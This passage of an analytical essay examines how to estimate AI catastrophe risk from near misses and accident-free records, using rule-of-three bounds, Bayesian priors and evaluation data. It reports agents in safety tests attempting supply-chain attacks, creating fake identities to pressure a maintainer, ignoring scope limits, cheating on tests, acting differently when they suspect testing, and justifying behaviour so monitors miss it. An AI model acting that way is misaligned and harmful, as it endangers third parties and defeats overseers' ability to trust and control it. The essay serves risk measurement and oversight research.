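A developer can also learn from a precursor without giving it a probability. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes that companies write a safety case before releasing a model and report any event that weakens one of its claims. If the case relies on agents being unable to reach the internet, the company would report an agent that gets online even if it does nothing there. These reports show which argument needs repair, but not which of two near misses is more serious when both weaken the same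 claim.

### When a precursor can stand in for a catastrophe

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they can't wait to see whether a drug saves lives, so they measure a surrogate endpoint, such as blood pressure or tumour size. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die, and many prescribed drugs that suppressed the irregular beats. A large American trial then gave one of two such drugs or a placebo to patients whose irregular beats the drugs had been shown to suppress. The drugs increased deaths even though they improved the surrogate, with 63 of 755 patients dying on the drugs compared with 26 of 743 on the placebo.

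A precursor can replace the outcome in a study of a safety practice if two conditions hold. It has to lie on a causal path to the catastrophe, and the practice has to affect the catastrophe through the precursor, with no important effect by another route. A simple identity shows what can go wrong with the second condition:

catastrophe rate = precursor rate × probability of catastrophe per precursor

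Suppose a developer trains its agents not to try to leave their test environment, and escapes fall by half. If the training works only on clumsy attempts, the remaining escapes will be the more skilful ones. Staff who see fewer alerts may also pay less attention to them. If these changes triple the chance that an escape ends in catastrophe, the overall risk rises by 50% (0.5 × 3 = 1.5), even though the published number of escapes has halved.

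Doctors test a surrogate measure by comparing its results with deaths across many trials. Nobody can do this for AI catastrophes because there haven't been any, but researchers can check the intermediate steps, such as whether models that attempt more attacks in simulations also attempt more when they have real internet access.

### Frequent small events and rare large ones

The best-known argument for counting minor events comes from Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company. In 1931 he claimed that for every accident causing a major injury, there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none. Safety managers drew this as a triangle and often concluded that reducing the injury-free accidents at the bottom would reduce the major injuries at the top in proportion.

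Critics such as Fred Manuele have pointed out that nobody can check Heinrich's original records and that serious accidents often have different causes from minor ones. For example, gloves prevent many cut fingers but don't prevent explosions. In 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that the company had mistaken its low rate of personal injuries for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions.

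A count of AI near misses can mislead in the same way. Suppose a developer's agents cause 1,000 near misses a year. In 990 of them, an agent opens a file outside its assigned folder, and each time the chance of catastrophe is one in ten million. In the other ten, an agent uses a stolen password, and the chance is one in 1,000. If the developer halves the file openings, its count of near misses falls by almost 50% but the risk falls by only 0.5%. Halving the uses of stolen passwords would cut the risk by almost 50% but lower the count by only 0.5%. A developer should therefore publish a separate count for each type of event, even when it can't assign probabilities to them.

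### What the UK's tests measured

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has published some of the few counts of AI precursors that include a denominator. In July 2026, it ran cybersecurity challenges 122 times with seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. That is 8% of runs, with a 95% confidence interval of about 4.5% to 14%.

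The most serious case was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people install. An agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 proposed a malicious change to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it, but the maintainer refused.

Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 involved unsanctioned actions (21%, interval 11% to 35%), compared with one of the 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (3%, interval 0.5% to 15%) and none of the other 44 runs. These intervals assume that the runs were independent, which wasn't entirely true. One agent left instructions and accounts on GitHub, which hosts the project, and later agents found and used them. Counting actions instead of runs would be worse, because one agent's sustained effort produced most of the 19 actions.

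The 8% rate applies only to the conditions of the test, which were very different from those in which ordinary customers' agents work. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks and had deliberately given the agents internet access. In some runs, a mistake in the task led the agent to believe it had no permitted way to succeed. OpenAI adds that the instructions named some systems as out of scope but did not explain how the agents could use the internet.

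AISI then built 100 simulated scenarios based partly on the July incident, with the same filters turned off but no real internet access. The agent faced a difficult challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. GPT-6 Astra delivered malicious code to a project outside the challenge in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). AISI's own report, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026), rounds these to 29% and 6%.

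With five runs of each scenario, or roughly 500 per model, the intervals are about 25% to 33% and 4% to 9%. These intervals are probably too narrow, because runs of the same scenario are likely to have similar results. But even if all five runs of each scenario ended the same way, leaving only 100 independent results per model, the intervals would be 21% to 39% and 3% to 13%. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the difference between the two models.

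*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, November 2026) reported results for eight models on this kind of test. The intervals in the table are again calculated as if runs were independent, so the true uncertainty is greater.

| Model | Developer | Runs | Delivered malicious code | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% | 56–64% |
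| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% | 27–37% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% | 5–13% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% | 5–10% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% | 0.4–2.3% |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% | 0.1–1.9% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% | 0–1.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% | 0–0.8% |

Mythos 5 had the highest rate both in the July runs and in the simulation. This mildly supports using the simulation as a surrogate, but AISI designed it after seeing what Mythos 5 had done, so the two results are not independent. A fairer check would be to publish simulated rates for new models first and then compare them with the models' behavior in real use.

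Tests like these could also supply estimates for some branches of an event tree. In the simulation, Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 54 of 200 runs and delivered malicious code in about 16, so roughly three in ten of the runs that reached the first stage may have reached the second. The true share could be higher, because Opus 4.8 ran out of working memory in most runs. Estimates for the later branches are still missing, because nobody has measured how often a real maintainer would accept the code, how many people would install it, or how much damage it would do.

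The simulation can measure the effect of a safety practice as well as the behavior of a model. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had attacked most often and added one sentence to its instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." The share of runs with a full attack fell from 52% (26 of 50, interval 39% to 65%) to 8% (4 of 49, interval 3% to 19%). This is good evidence that clear instructions reduce this precursor in these scenarios. It is weaker evidence about catastrophes, because in the remaining attacks the agent ignored an explicit limit.

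### Which measures are worth tracking

Four measures are plausible candidates for regular publication by AI developers.

| Measure | Relation to a catastrophe | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Unsanctioned actions per run | On the path, if the action is a step towards serious harm | Depends heavily on the tasks and on the definition |
| Time to detection | Determines whether people can intervene in time | Leaves out whatever nobody has found |
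| Share of activity monitored | Describes a safeguard rather than an event | The unmonitored part may be the most dangerous |
| Awareness of being tested | Not on the path, but affects trust in test results | Models may not state it |

The rate of unsanctioned actions is the closest measure to the NRC's precursors, but different tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on its own evaluations, which include a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. AISI found the reverse. Both may be right, since a model could behave better in ordinary coding and worse when every permitted approach to a hard challenge has failed. A model's rate is therefore close to meaningless without the conditions under which it was measured.

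Time to detection matters because staff can't interrupt an attack they haven't noticed. In the AISI incident, the unsanctioned actions began on 25 July, and a security alert on 28 July led staff to stop all the runs within an hour. But an average detection time covers only the incidents that someone has found. Suppose a developer finds four incidents after two days each, while a fifth goes unnoticed for 200 days. Its average is two days until it finds the fifth, then rises to almost 42 days, even though the developer has become better at searching. Planted incidents avoid this problem because the developer knows when each one began.

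The measure should also include incidents that people report. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. A developer that timed only its automated alerts would leave out many of its slowest detections.

The share of activity monitored is easy to calculate, but it can be much higher than the share of misbehaviour monitored. If a developer monitors 92% of its runs but agents misbehave ten times as often in the other 8%, its monitors cover only about 53% of the misbehaviour.

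Measuring how often models suspect they are being tested is mainly a way to check the other measures. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model follows its developers' intentions, in only 2% of runs. Later Anthropic models suspected this much more often. Their near-zero attack rates could mean that Anthropic improved its training, or that the models behave well when they recognise a test.

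A model may also conclude that its surroundings are simulated and attack because it thinks nobody will get hurt. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its commands were fabricated, compared with 24% for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10% for the others. This kind of awareness could make a model look more dangerous than it is in real use, whereas the first kind makes it look safer. Researchers can't simply correct for either, because they learn of both mostly from what the model writes, which may not reflect its real reasons. In the July incident, Mythos 5 described the real maintainer as part of the exercise, but AISI judged its evidence for this invalid.

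### When a measure becomes a target

Once a regulator or a board rewards a low number, people find ways to lower it that don't reduce the risk. Suppose a developer records 30 unsanctioned actions in 1,000 difficult runs, a rate of 3%. If it adds 9,000 simple runs in which nothing can go wrong, the rate falls to 0.3%. It could also give agents broader permissions, so the same actions count as sanctioned, or train its next model on scenarios that resemble the official test.

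Training against a monitor can be especially harmful. If a developer rewards its agents when the monitor finds nothing suspicious in their written reasoning, the agents may learn to write innocent explanations for the same actions. Järviniemi and colleagues point to a warning of this problem in Anthropic's analysis of an earlier incident. Anthropic found that one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model justified it in its reasoning. Nobody has shown that training against a monitor caused this, but the recorded rate of such behaviour would have been too low whatever the cause.

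Agents also pursue targets by forbidden means. In July, AISI reported cheating in all its tests of cyber capability. Its staff read transcripts by hand to keep cheating out of the published scores. To the best of AISI's knowledge, no model has cheated without being caught, but AISI can't count cheating that nobody detected.

Outsiders can limit these distortions by keeping some scenarios secret, replacing them regularly, and fixing the mix of tasks before comparing two periods. It also helps to publish measures together when gaming one tends to make the other look worse. For example, a developer that lowers its count of unsanctioned actions by looking less carefully will also catch fewer planted incidents. Secret scenarios make the test harder for other researchers to check, so an independent body would have to hold them.

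### Resilience or vulnerability

Even with an accurate count of near misses, people may interpret them differently. If a safeguard stops an attack, one manager may conclude that the system is resilient and another that it nearly failed. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley found that participants rated the manager of a space mission more favourably when it escaped failure by luck than when it failed, although the manager's decisions were the same. In a second task, participants who knew of earlier near misses made riskier choices than those who did not. In a 2012 study with Matthew Cronin, they found that people became more cautious when the description of a near miss stressed how close the disaster had come.

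These were mostly experiments with hypothetical decisions, so they don't show how strong the effect is among engineers at an AI developer. But a developer that resumes testing more confidently after each blocked escape would be making the same mistake.

The AISI incident supports both readings. The maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment. AISI credits human review and good security practice with limiting the damage. It also concedes that in several cases worse damage was only narrowly avoided, that this depended on people being vigilant, and that no technical barrier would reliably stop a more capable agent.

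The NRC's method partly guards against false comfort, because analysts don't assume a safeguard is certain to work just because it worked this time. They would assign maintainer review its usual probability of failure. AISI could estimate that probability by having consenting maintainers review similarly disguised code, mixed in with genuine proposals, over several months. Approval of one malicious change in 100 would suggest that the July refusal came from a reliable safeguard, while approval of 30 in 100 would suggest it was mostly luck.

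## What the absence of a catastrophe says about the risk

Scoring precursors requires guesses about how often a near miss would have ended in disaster. Pointing out that frontier developers have released many models without a catastrophe requires no such guesses, but this record is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds.

### The rule of three

Suppose five developers have each trained and run frontier models for five years without a catastrophe, which makes 25 developer-years. If every developer-year carries the same probability p of a catastrophe, and the years are independent, the chance of no catastrophe in n developer-years is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

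(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

If no catastrophe occurs in n developer-years, the rule of three puts the 95% upper confidence bound on the annual rate per developer at about 3/n. For 25 developer-years the bound is 12%, or 11.3% by the exact formula, 1 − 0.05^(1/25). Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 5,000 years for six developers.

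Counting agent runs instead of years makes the upper bound on the risk look much smaller but hardly helps. After 100 million runs without a catastrophe, the bound is three catastrophes per 100 million runs. If developers make another 100 million runs the following year, the bound still allows an average of three catastrophes that year.

*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that the 95% describes the test, meaning that if the true rate were above the bound, there would be at most a 5% chance of seeing no failures. It is not the probability that the rate is below the bound, which depends on what we believed before we saw the record.

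### How physicists misread a bound

The best-documented misuse of such a bound comes from physics. In 1999, before the particle collider RHIC opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, physicists considered whether it might create "killer strangelets". These hypothetical particles would turn the matter around them into more strangelets until they had consumed the Earth. Busza and colleagues pointed out that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions on the Moon for 4.5 billion years. Since the Moon is still there, they concluded that the probability of a catastrophe at RHIC could not be very high.

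Busza and colleagues calculated upper bounds on the risk under three sets of assumptions. They said that two of the bounds, about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 over the collider's ten-year life, left "a comfortable margin of error". Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, replied that no sane person would try to reassure the public with a 1 in 10,000 bound on the risk of destroying the Earth. After he criticised the paper, the physicists removed the phrase and stopped judging whether their bounds were acceptable. But Brookhaven had already used the original version to reassure the public, and Kent knew of no effort to publicise the revised one.

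A second group used the observed rate of supernovae to derive a bound of 1 in 50 million over the same ten years. They concluded that it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years. But that is 50 million times as long, so their bound was compatible with a high probability of destroying the Earth in that time.

Kent stressed that all these figures were bounds, not estimates. They were equally compatible with a risk of zero, which he thought was the true risk if current physics was correct. To judge whether a bound was reassuring on its own, he suggested asking whether we would go ahead if we knew the risk equalled the bound. With six billion people alive at the time, a 1 in 50 million risk of killing everyone amounted to 120 expected deaths. Kent doubted that anyone would have authorised an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

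The bound for AI developers fails Kent's test. If each of five developers had an 11.3% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe a year would be 45%, which no regulator would accept. Twenty-five developer-years without a catastrophe therefore cannot show that the industry is safe, but they also give no reason to think the risk is anywhere near 11%.

Kent later noticed that the Moon's survival was weaker evidence than it had seemed. Busza and colleagues had set their bounds at the point where cosmic rays would have produced an average of one dangerous strangelet on the Moon over its lifetime. At that rate, the Moon would still have had a 37% chance of surviving. The usual 95% standard requires an average of three strangelets (the rule of three), so the bounds should have been three times as high.

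### How the estimate depends on prior beliefs

To get an estimate instead of a bound, researchers can use Bayesian inference. They describe their uncertainty about the rate before seeing the data as a prior distribution, then update it. For a common family of priors, the calculation is simple. The prior has a mean rate m and a weight w, the number of developer-years of evidence it is worth. After n years without a catastrophe, the new mean is

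estimated rate = w × m ÷ (w + n)

The table applies this formula to 25 clean developer-years. The last two priors are invented.

| Prior | Weight (developer-years) | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform: every rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely | 2 | 50% | 3.7% (1 in 27) |
| Jeffreys: rates near 0% and 100% are more likely | 1 | 50% | 1.9% |
| Confident optimist | 100 | 0.1% | 0.08% |
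| Confident pessimist | 100 | 10% | 8% |

Statisticians often use the uniform and Jeffreys priors when they want to assume as little as possible. The estimates from these two priors differ by a factor of two, and under both, half of all developer-years are expected to end in catastrophe before any data are considered, which hardly anyone believes. The optimist and the pessimist disagree by a factor of 100 before they see the record, and still do after seeing it.

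Different priors lead to similar estimates when there is plenty of data, but when there have been no failures, Zhao and colleagues warn that the result is very sensitive to the prior, including any details that researchers chose only to make the mathematics easier. Anyone who publishes a single estimate of the risk based on a record without failures should therefore also publish the prior and show what estimates other reasonable priors would give.

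### The limits of testing

Engineers encountered this problem decades before AI developers did. In 1993, civil aircraft had to have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, asked whether testing could show that software was that reliable. They found that if all we know about a program is that it has run for t hours without failing, it has an even chance of running for another t hours before it fails. For an even chance of a billion hours without a failure, we would first have to test the program for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

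By the same reasoning, 25 developer-years without a catastrophe imply a 50% chance of another 25 without one, which five developers would complete in five years. This shows how little we can infer from the record alone. A forecast would also use what else we know about AI developers.

Even when engineers fix each fault as it appears, each further improvement in reliability takes longer to achieve and to demonstrate, because testing tends to find the most frequent faults first. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose engineers fixed a fault after each failure. After 40 failures, the total testing time was 22 times the system's estimated average time between failures. After 130 failures, the ratio had risen to 70.

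*Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, similarly concluded that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence that self-driving cars are safe. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, self-driving cars would need to drive 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles, without a fatal accident to show with 95% confidence that they are at least as safe. The study calculated that some other safety claims would require hundreds of billions of miles. Existing test fleets would take tens and sometimes hundreds of years to drive the distances in the study.

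Some later writers cited the 1993 paper as if it had set a fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, reply that they never set one, because the limit depends on the system and on what evidence engineers can collect. They also note that cheaper computers have made very long simulated tests feasible. The main doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether the software that checks the results can recognise every failure.

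If a developer put its agents through a million simulated runs and found no catastrophic action, the upper bound on the rate of such actions in the simulation would be three per million runs. But models can suspect that their surroundings are fake, as GPT-6 Astra often did in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation. The bound may not apply to real use if such a model behaves differently there.

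### Conservative Bayesian inference

Most engineers know something about a system before they test it, but the RAND calculation does not use this knowledge. A full Bayesian analysis does, but it requires a complete prior distribution, which few people could justify. Zhao and colleagues offer a compromise called conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a few prior beliefs and the result is calculated for the worst case consistent with those beliefs.

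For a self-driving car, the assessor states three things before the road tests begin:

- **An engineering goal (g):** the rate of fatal accidents the developers tried to achieve, for example 100 times lower than that of human drivers.
- **A prior confidence (c):** the probability that the car already meets this goal, based on evidence such as simulations and checks of its emergency braking.
- **A floor:** the lowest rate that is physically possible, since a tyre can burst even if the software is perfect.

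Infinitely many prior distributions fit these statements. The method uses the one that leaves us least confident, after the test, that the rate is below the required bound b. If there have been no accidents, this worst-case prior places probability c exactly at the goal and the remaining 1 − c just above b. The remainder is just above b because a car that is only slightly too dangerous is the hardest to tell apart from a safe one. A much more dangerous car would probably have had an accident already.

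After n trials without an accident, our confidence that the rate is below b is at least

c(1 − g)ⁿ ÷ (c(1 − g)ⁿ + (1 − c)(1 − b)ⁿ)

The floor does not appear in this formula because it matters only if there have been accidents.

Zhao and colleagues used the formula to calculate how far a car must drive without a fatal accident before we can be 95% confident that it is as safe as a human driver. An assessor who was 90% confident beforehand that the car met its goal needs 69 million miles, and one who was only 10% confident needs 476 million. The RAND method gives 275 million, so good prior evidence can replace a great deal of testing.

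We can apply the same formula to an AI developer, using invented targets. Suppose a regulator wants to be 95% confident that the developer causes fewer than one catastrophe per 1,000 years, and the developer's engineering goal was one per 100,000 years.

| Confidence beforehand that the goal is met | Confidence after 25 clean developer-years | Clean developer-years needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
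| 90% | 90.2% | About 750 |
| 50% | 50.6% | About 3,000 |
| 10% | 10.2% | About 5,200 |

In each case, 25 developer-years without a catastrophe barely change the assessor's confidence. Nearly all of that confidence has to come from other evidence, such as tests of individual safeguards. For a self-driving car, this evidence might concern a simple backup system that can stop the car, which engineers can check by conventional methods. The closest equivalent for an AI agent is probably a barrier between the agent and the internet. But such barriers failed repeatedly in 2026, so 90% confidence based on one would be hard to justify.

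The method has two limitations. First, a clean record, however long, cannot support a claim that the rate is lower than the engineering goal. Second, the worst-case prior depends on whether a regulator wants to know the expected rate or the probability that the rate is below a bound. Using the wrong prior makes the system look safer than the assessor's beliefs justify.

Strigini (2025), who worked on both the 1993 paper and the self-driving car study, summarises the lesson of this research in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, writing that confidence after a period of safe operation depends heavily on how confident we could be before it. He accepts that the assumptions behind these calculations, such as an unchanging system, are normally wrong. But he thinks the calculations are still useful because they show what we could claim under the best possible conditions, and evidence that is too weak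 even then is certainly too weak in practice.

### Whether the assumptions hold for AI

**Independent trials.** The rule of three treats every developer-year as an independent trial, but the links between developers make this doubtful. In the extreme case, whatever prevented a catastrophe in a given year protected all five developers. The 25 developer-years would then count as only five independent trials, and the upper bound on each developer's yearly risk would be 45% instead of 11%.

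Agent runs are even less independent. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) collects several reasons why software failures cluster. One failure can corrupt a program's internal state and make the next more likely, for example, or the program's operating conditions can become steadily more difficult. The attack on Hugging Face showed another reason, as the agents involved recruited and instructed one another. Salako and Zhao find that assuming independence is sometimes harmless. But if an assessor doubts independence and was not confident enough in the system before testing, a long run without failures can eventually reduce their confidence, because it also fits a system whose failures are rare and come in large clusters.

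A bound based on the whole record assumes that the risk has been constant. If the risk is rising, the bound is too low for the present. For example, if each developer's underlying rate of catastrophes had doubled every year for five years, a clean record would be compatible with a risk of up to 27% per developer in the fifth year and 46% in the sixth. If safeguards have improved faster than capabilities, the current risk could be lower than the average. The record alone is not enough to tell which is happening, and with each new model it is unclear how much of the evidence from the previous one still applies.

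Developers also change their systems after serious failures. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments*, point out that engineers normally redesign a robot after it fails catastrophically, which makes the failure data obsolete. The data on the version in use will therefore almost always be free of catastrophes, whether that version is safe or has just been lucky so far.

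**A clean record is evidence only about catastrophes that people would have recognised.** Nobody would overlook an explosion that killed 1,000 people, but people might not connect it to an AI system. Other disasters could begin long before anyone noticed, for example if an agent hid malicious code in widely used software and the code did nothing for two years. Even the January break-in by a Claude model went unnoticed for months. If people would have recognised only half of all AI catastrophes by now, the upper bound on the risk after 25 developer-years without a known catastrophe doubles to about 23% a year.

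**Systems able to cause a catastrophe.** This is the most doubtful assumption, because many of the 25 developer-years involved models that could do little harm even without safeguards. If a developer's chatbot can only answer questions and is too weak to help anyone build a weapon, there will be no catastrophe whether the developer is careful or reckless. If the same developer later gives a much more capable model access to passwords, software tools and the internet, we can learn almost nothing from the chatbot years about how well the developer will control the new model.

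If only three of the 25 developer-years involved systems that could have caused a catastrophe, the upper bound for such systems is 63% a year. The right number of developer-years to count is hard to determine. The agents of 2026 could break into companies, but nobody has shown how many could have caused mass deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Researchers who cite the absence of a catastrophe should therefore say which systems they are counting and what evidence they have that those systems could have caused one.

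### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Some catastrophes could not appear in any historical record because they would leave nobody to write one. In *Anthropic Shadow* (2010), Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argued that this makes the past look safer than it was. The name comes from anthropic reasoning, the study of how our own existence affects what we can observe, not from the company Anthropic.

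Their basic argument needs only two probabilities. Let P be the chance that a certain kind of disaster struck in the past, and Q the chance that humanity would survive it. Among all the possible histories in which people are alive to look back, the share that contain the disaster is

PQ ÷ (1 − P + PQ)

If a disaster has a 50% chance of happening and people have a 10% chance of surviving it, only 9% of the histories that leave survivors include the disaster. Survivors who estimated the risk from their own history would therefore underestimate it by a factor of 5.5, on average. If nobody could survive the disaster, no survivors would find one in their history, however likely it had been.

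The effect is small for most of the AI disasters that regulators worry about. If an AI system helped to cause an attack that killed 10,000 people, billions would remain to record it. Q is then practically 1, so the formula gives practically P. The anthropic shadow therefore does not explain why we have seen no catastrophes of this size.

Researchers also disagree about whether survivors should treat their own survival as evidence about the risk. Suppose we think AI is equally likely to carry a 10% annual risk of human extinction or no risk. Humanity would survive 25 years with probability 7% in the first case and 100% in the second. After 25 years of survival, an ordinary Bayesian update would reduce the probability of the dangerous case from 50% to about 7%. Someone who accepts a strong version of the anthropic shadow would leave it at 50%, because anyone who checks is bound to find that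 humanity has survived.

Critics can reply that survival is evidence that AI is safe, because people are more likely to be alive after 25 years if it is. This reply assumes that we may treat our own existence as something that could have turned out otherwise, which philosophers still dispute. Regulators can interpret the current record without settling the question, because even if survival counts as ordinary evidence, the rule of three still allows an annual risk of 11% after 25 years without a catastrophe.

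Researchers can also look for evidence that does not depend on whether observers survived. The Moon's continued existence is an example, because people on Earth could probably have lived to see it destroyed. For AI, the equivalents are smaller disasters and near misses, which leave many people alive to report them.

### What a clean record counts against

People who are optimistic about AI can reasonably object that a prediction that widespread use of AI would soon lead to disaster should lose credibility if it did not. The table shows by how much, for five possible rates that we initially consider equally likely.

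| Catastrophes per developer-year | Chance of 25 clean developer-years | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4% | 20% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 7% | 20% | 3% |
| 5% | 28% | 20% | 13% |
| 1% | 78% | 20% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 98% | 20% | 46% |

The record practically rules out the highest rate and lowers the average expected rate from 7.2% to 1.5% a year. Anyone who expected early disaster should accept this large change. But the record hardly helps distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 0.1%, a difference that would matter enormously to a regulator.

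Optimists can strengthen their case by focusing on systems that were capable of doing harm. According to California's attorney general, OpenAI has admitted to 80 or more losses of control. None is known to have led to a catastrophe. If the incidents were independent, the upper bound on the risk of catastrophe is about 3.7% per loss of control. This evidence is more relevant than years of harmless chatbots, because at least some of these agents were able to attack real companies. But a 3.7% risk would still mean an average of three catastrophes in the next 80 such incidents, and the evidence is weaker if many of the 80 were minor or related, as they may have been.

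The optimists' argument does not work against people who expect disaster only once AI systems reach a certain level of capability. Suppose we consider three possibilities equally likely: AI has been dangerous from the start, with a 10% risk of catastrophe per developer-year; it will become that dangerous only when systems are more capable; or it will never be dangerous. After 25 developer-years without a catastrophe, the probability of the first falls from 33% to 3%. The other two each rise to 48%, because we would expect no catastrophe so far under either. The clean record therefore makes a later disaster more likely than we thought before.

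This also makes the prediction of a later disaster easy to abuse. People who expected a catastrophe from the models of 2023 could postpone the predicted date each time nothing happens, as supporters of what Lakatos called a degenerating research programme do. They can avoid this by saying in advance which capabilities they consider dangerous and how soon they expect a catastrophe after developers deploy systems that have them. Optimists should likewise say in advance how many years without a catastrophe, with such systems deployed, would support their view.

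## How long evidence stays valid as models change

A clean record, an audit or an experiment describes the models a developer was running at the time. Developers replace their models so quickly that the evidence may be out of date before anyone publishes it.

The research organisation Epoch AI combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of model capability. Between February 2024 and June 2026, 17 models in turn took first place and held it for a median of about seven weeks. Before that, GPT-4 had held it for 352 days. Epoch AI counts any increase as a change of leader, and several leads would be moderately longer if it counted only statistically significant increases. Individual companies release new models nearly as often. In Epoch AI's data, Anthropic released four versions of Claude Opus between November 2025 and May 2026, on average nine weeks apart.

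Studies of developers usually take longer than that. Apollo Research planned to spend four months at OpenAI. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat took two years. At the same pace, Anthropic would release about a dozen versions in that time. Even a quick investigation can start too late. By the time outside investigators came to OpenAI's offices, the company had stopped using the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

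### What a new model changes

A new model undermines only some earlier conclusions. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote templates for safety arguments about autonomous systems that use machine learning. They recommend listing the "defeaters" of each claim, the reasons it might not hold. An AI developer's list might start with these changes.

| What changes | Conclusion that no longer follows | Example |
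|---|---|---|
| Capability | The barrier is secure because no agent has got past it | A better agent finds a flaw that earlier ones missed |
| Tools | The agents don't cause this kind of harm | Agents can make payments for the first time |
| Autonomy | A higher incident rate per run means less careful agents | Runs last two days instead of five minutes |
| Users | Customers will have as few incidents as the trial did | Programmers tried out the agent, but hospitals now use it |
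| Safeguards and monitoring | More recorded incidents mean more dangerous agents | A new monitor catches events that the old one missed |

Behaviour can also change sharply from one model to the next, in either direction. In the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attack test, the attack rate fell from 60% to 0.3% between Anthropic's Mythos 5 and its successor, but rose from 0% to 32% over three OpenAI models. Predictions based on the previous model's result would have been badly wrong most of the time.

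Evidence that a barrier failed tends to stay valid longer than evidence that it held. If an agent escaped through a flaw, a more capable successor probably could too until someone repairs the flaw, but a barrier that stopped a weaker agent may not stop a stronger one.

### Discounting older runs

A simple way to allow for change is to give older evidence less weight. Suppose each generation of models completes n runs without a failure, and each older generation's runs count half as much as the next one's. The total evidence is then

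n × (1 + ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …) < 2n

However long the record is, it counts as at most twice the latest generation's runs. If each generation has one million runs without a failure, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the failure rate of three per million from the latest generation alone. Adding all earlier generations lowers that bound to no less than about 1.5 per million.

A new model has no runs of its own on the day it is released. Its predecessor's million runs now count as half a million, the million from the generation before that count as a quarter of a million, and so on. The total is therefore at most one million, and the bound returns to three per million. Growth in use makes old evidence matter even less. If each generation makes three times as many runs as the one before, all the earlier generations together add at most a fifth to the evidence from the latest one.

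The weight of one half is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If older runs kept 90% of their weight from one generation to the next, the total could reach ten times the latest generation's runs, and the bound could fall to 0.3 per million. Discounting also can't correct misleading evidence. If a new model fails ten times as often as the old one, counting the old model's clean runs at any weight above zero makes the new model look safer than it is.

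### When the new version is no worse

Engineers of self-driving cars have studied this problem more carefully. Standard statistical methods assume a constant probability of failure, so a company that followed them strictly would have to restart its road tests after every software update. Zhao and colleagues extended conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the most pessimistic prior consistent with an assessor's stated beliefs, to cases where the car or its surroundings have changed. The assessor must state how confident they are that the new situation is no worse than the old one.

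*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) explains why this assumption has to be worded carefully. In one example from earlier work, confidence in the new version peaked after about 500 million clean trips by the old version and then began to fall, although we would expect every clean trip to increase it. This happened because the assessor had not ruled out that the old version was almost perfect and the new one slightly too dangerous. A very long clean record made it more likely that the old version was almost perfect, and so made this combination more likely too.

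The problem disappears if the assessor's confidence that the change did no harm doesn't depend on how safe the old version was. This assumption is reasonable when engineers add an independent monitor that can only make the car safer, because the new version then fails only where the old one would have. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent is adding a second network block around an unchanged model.

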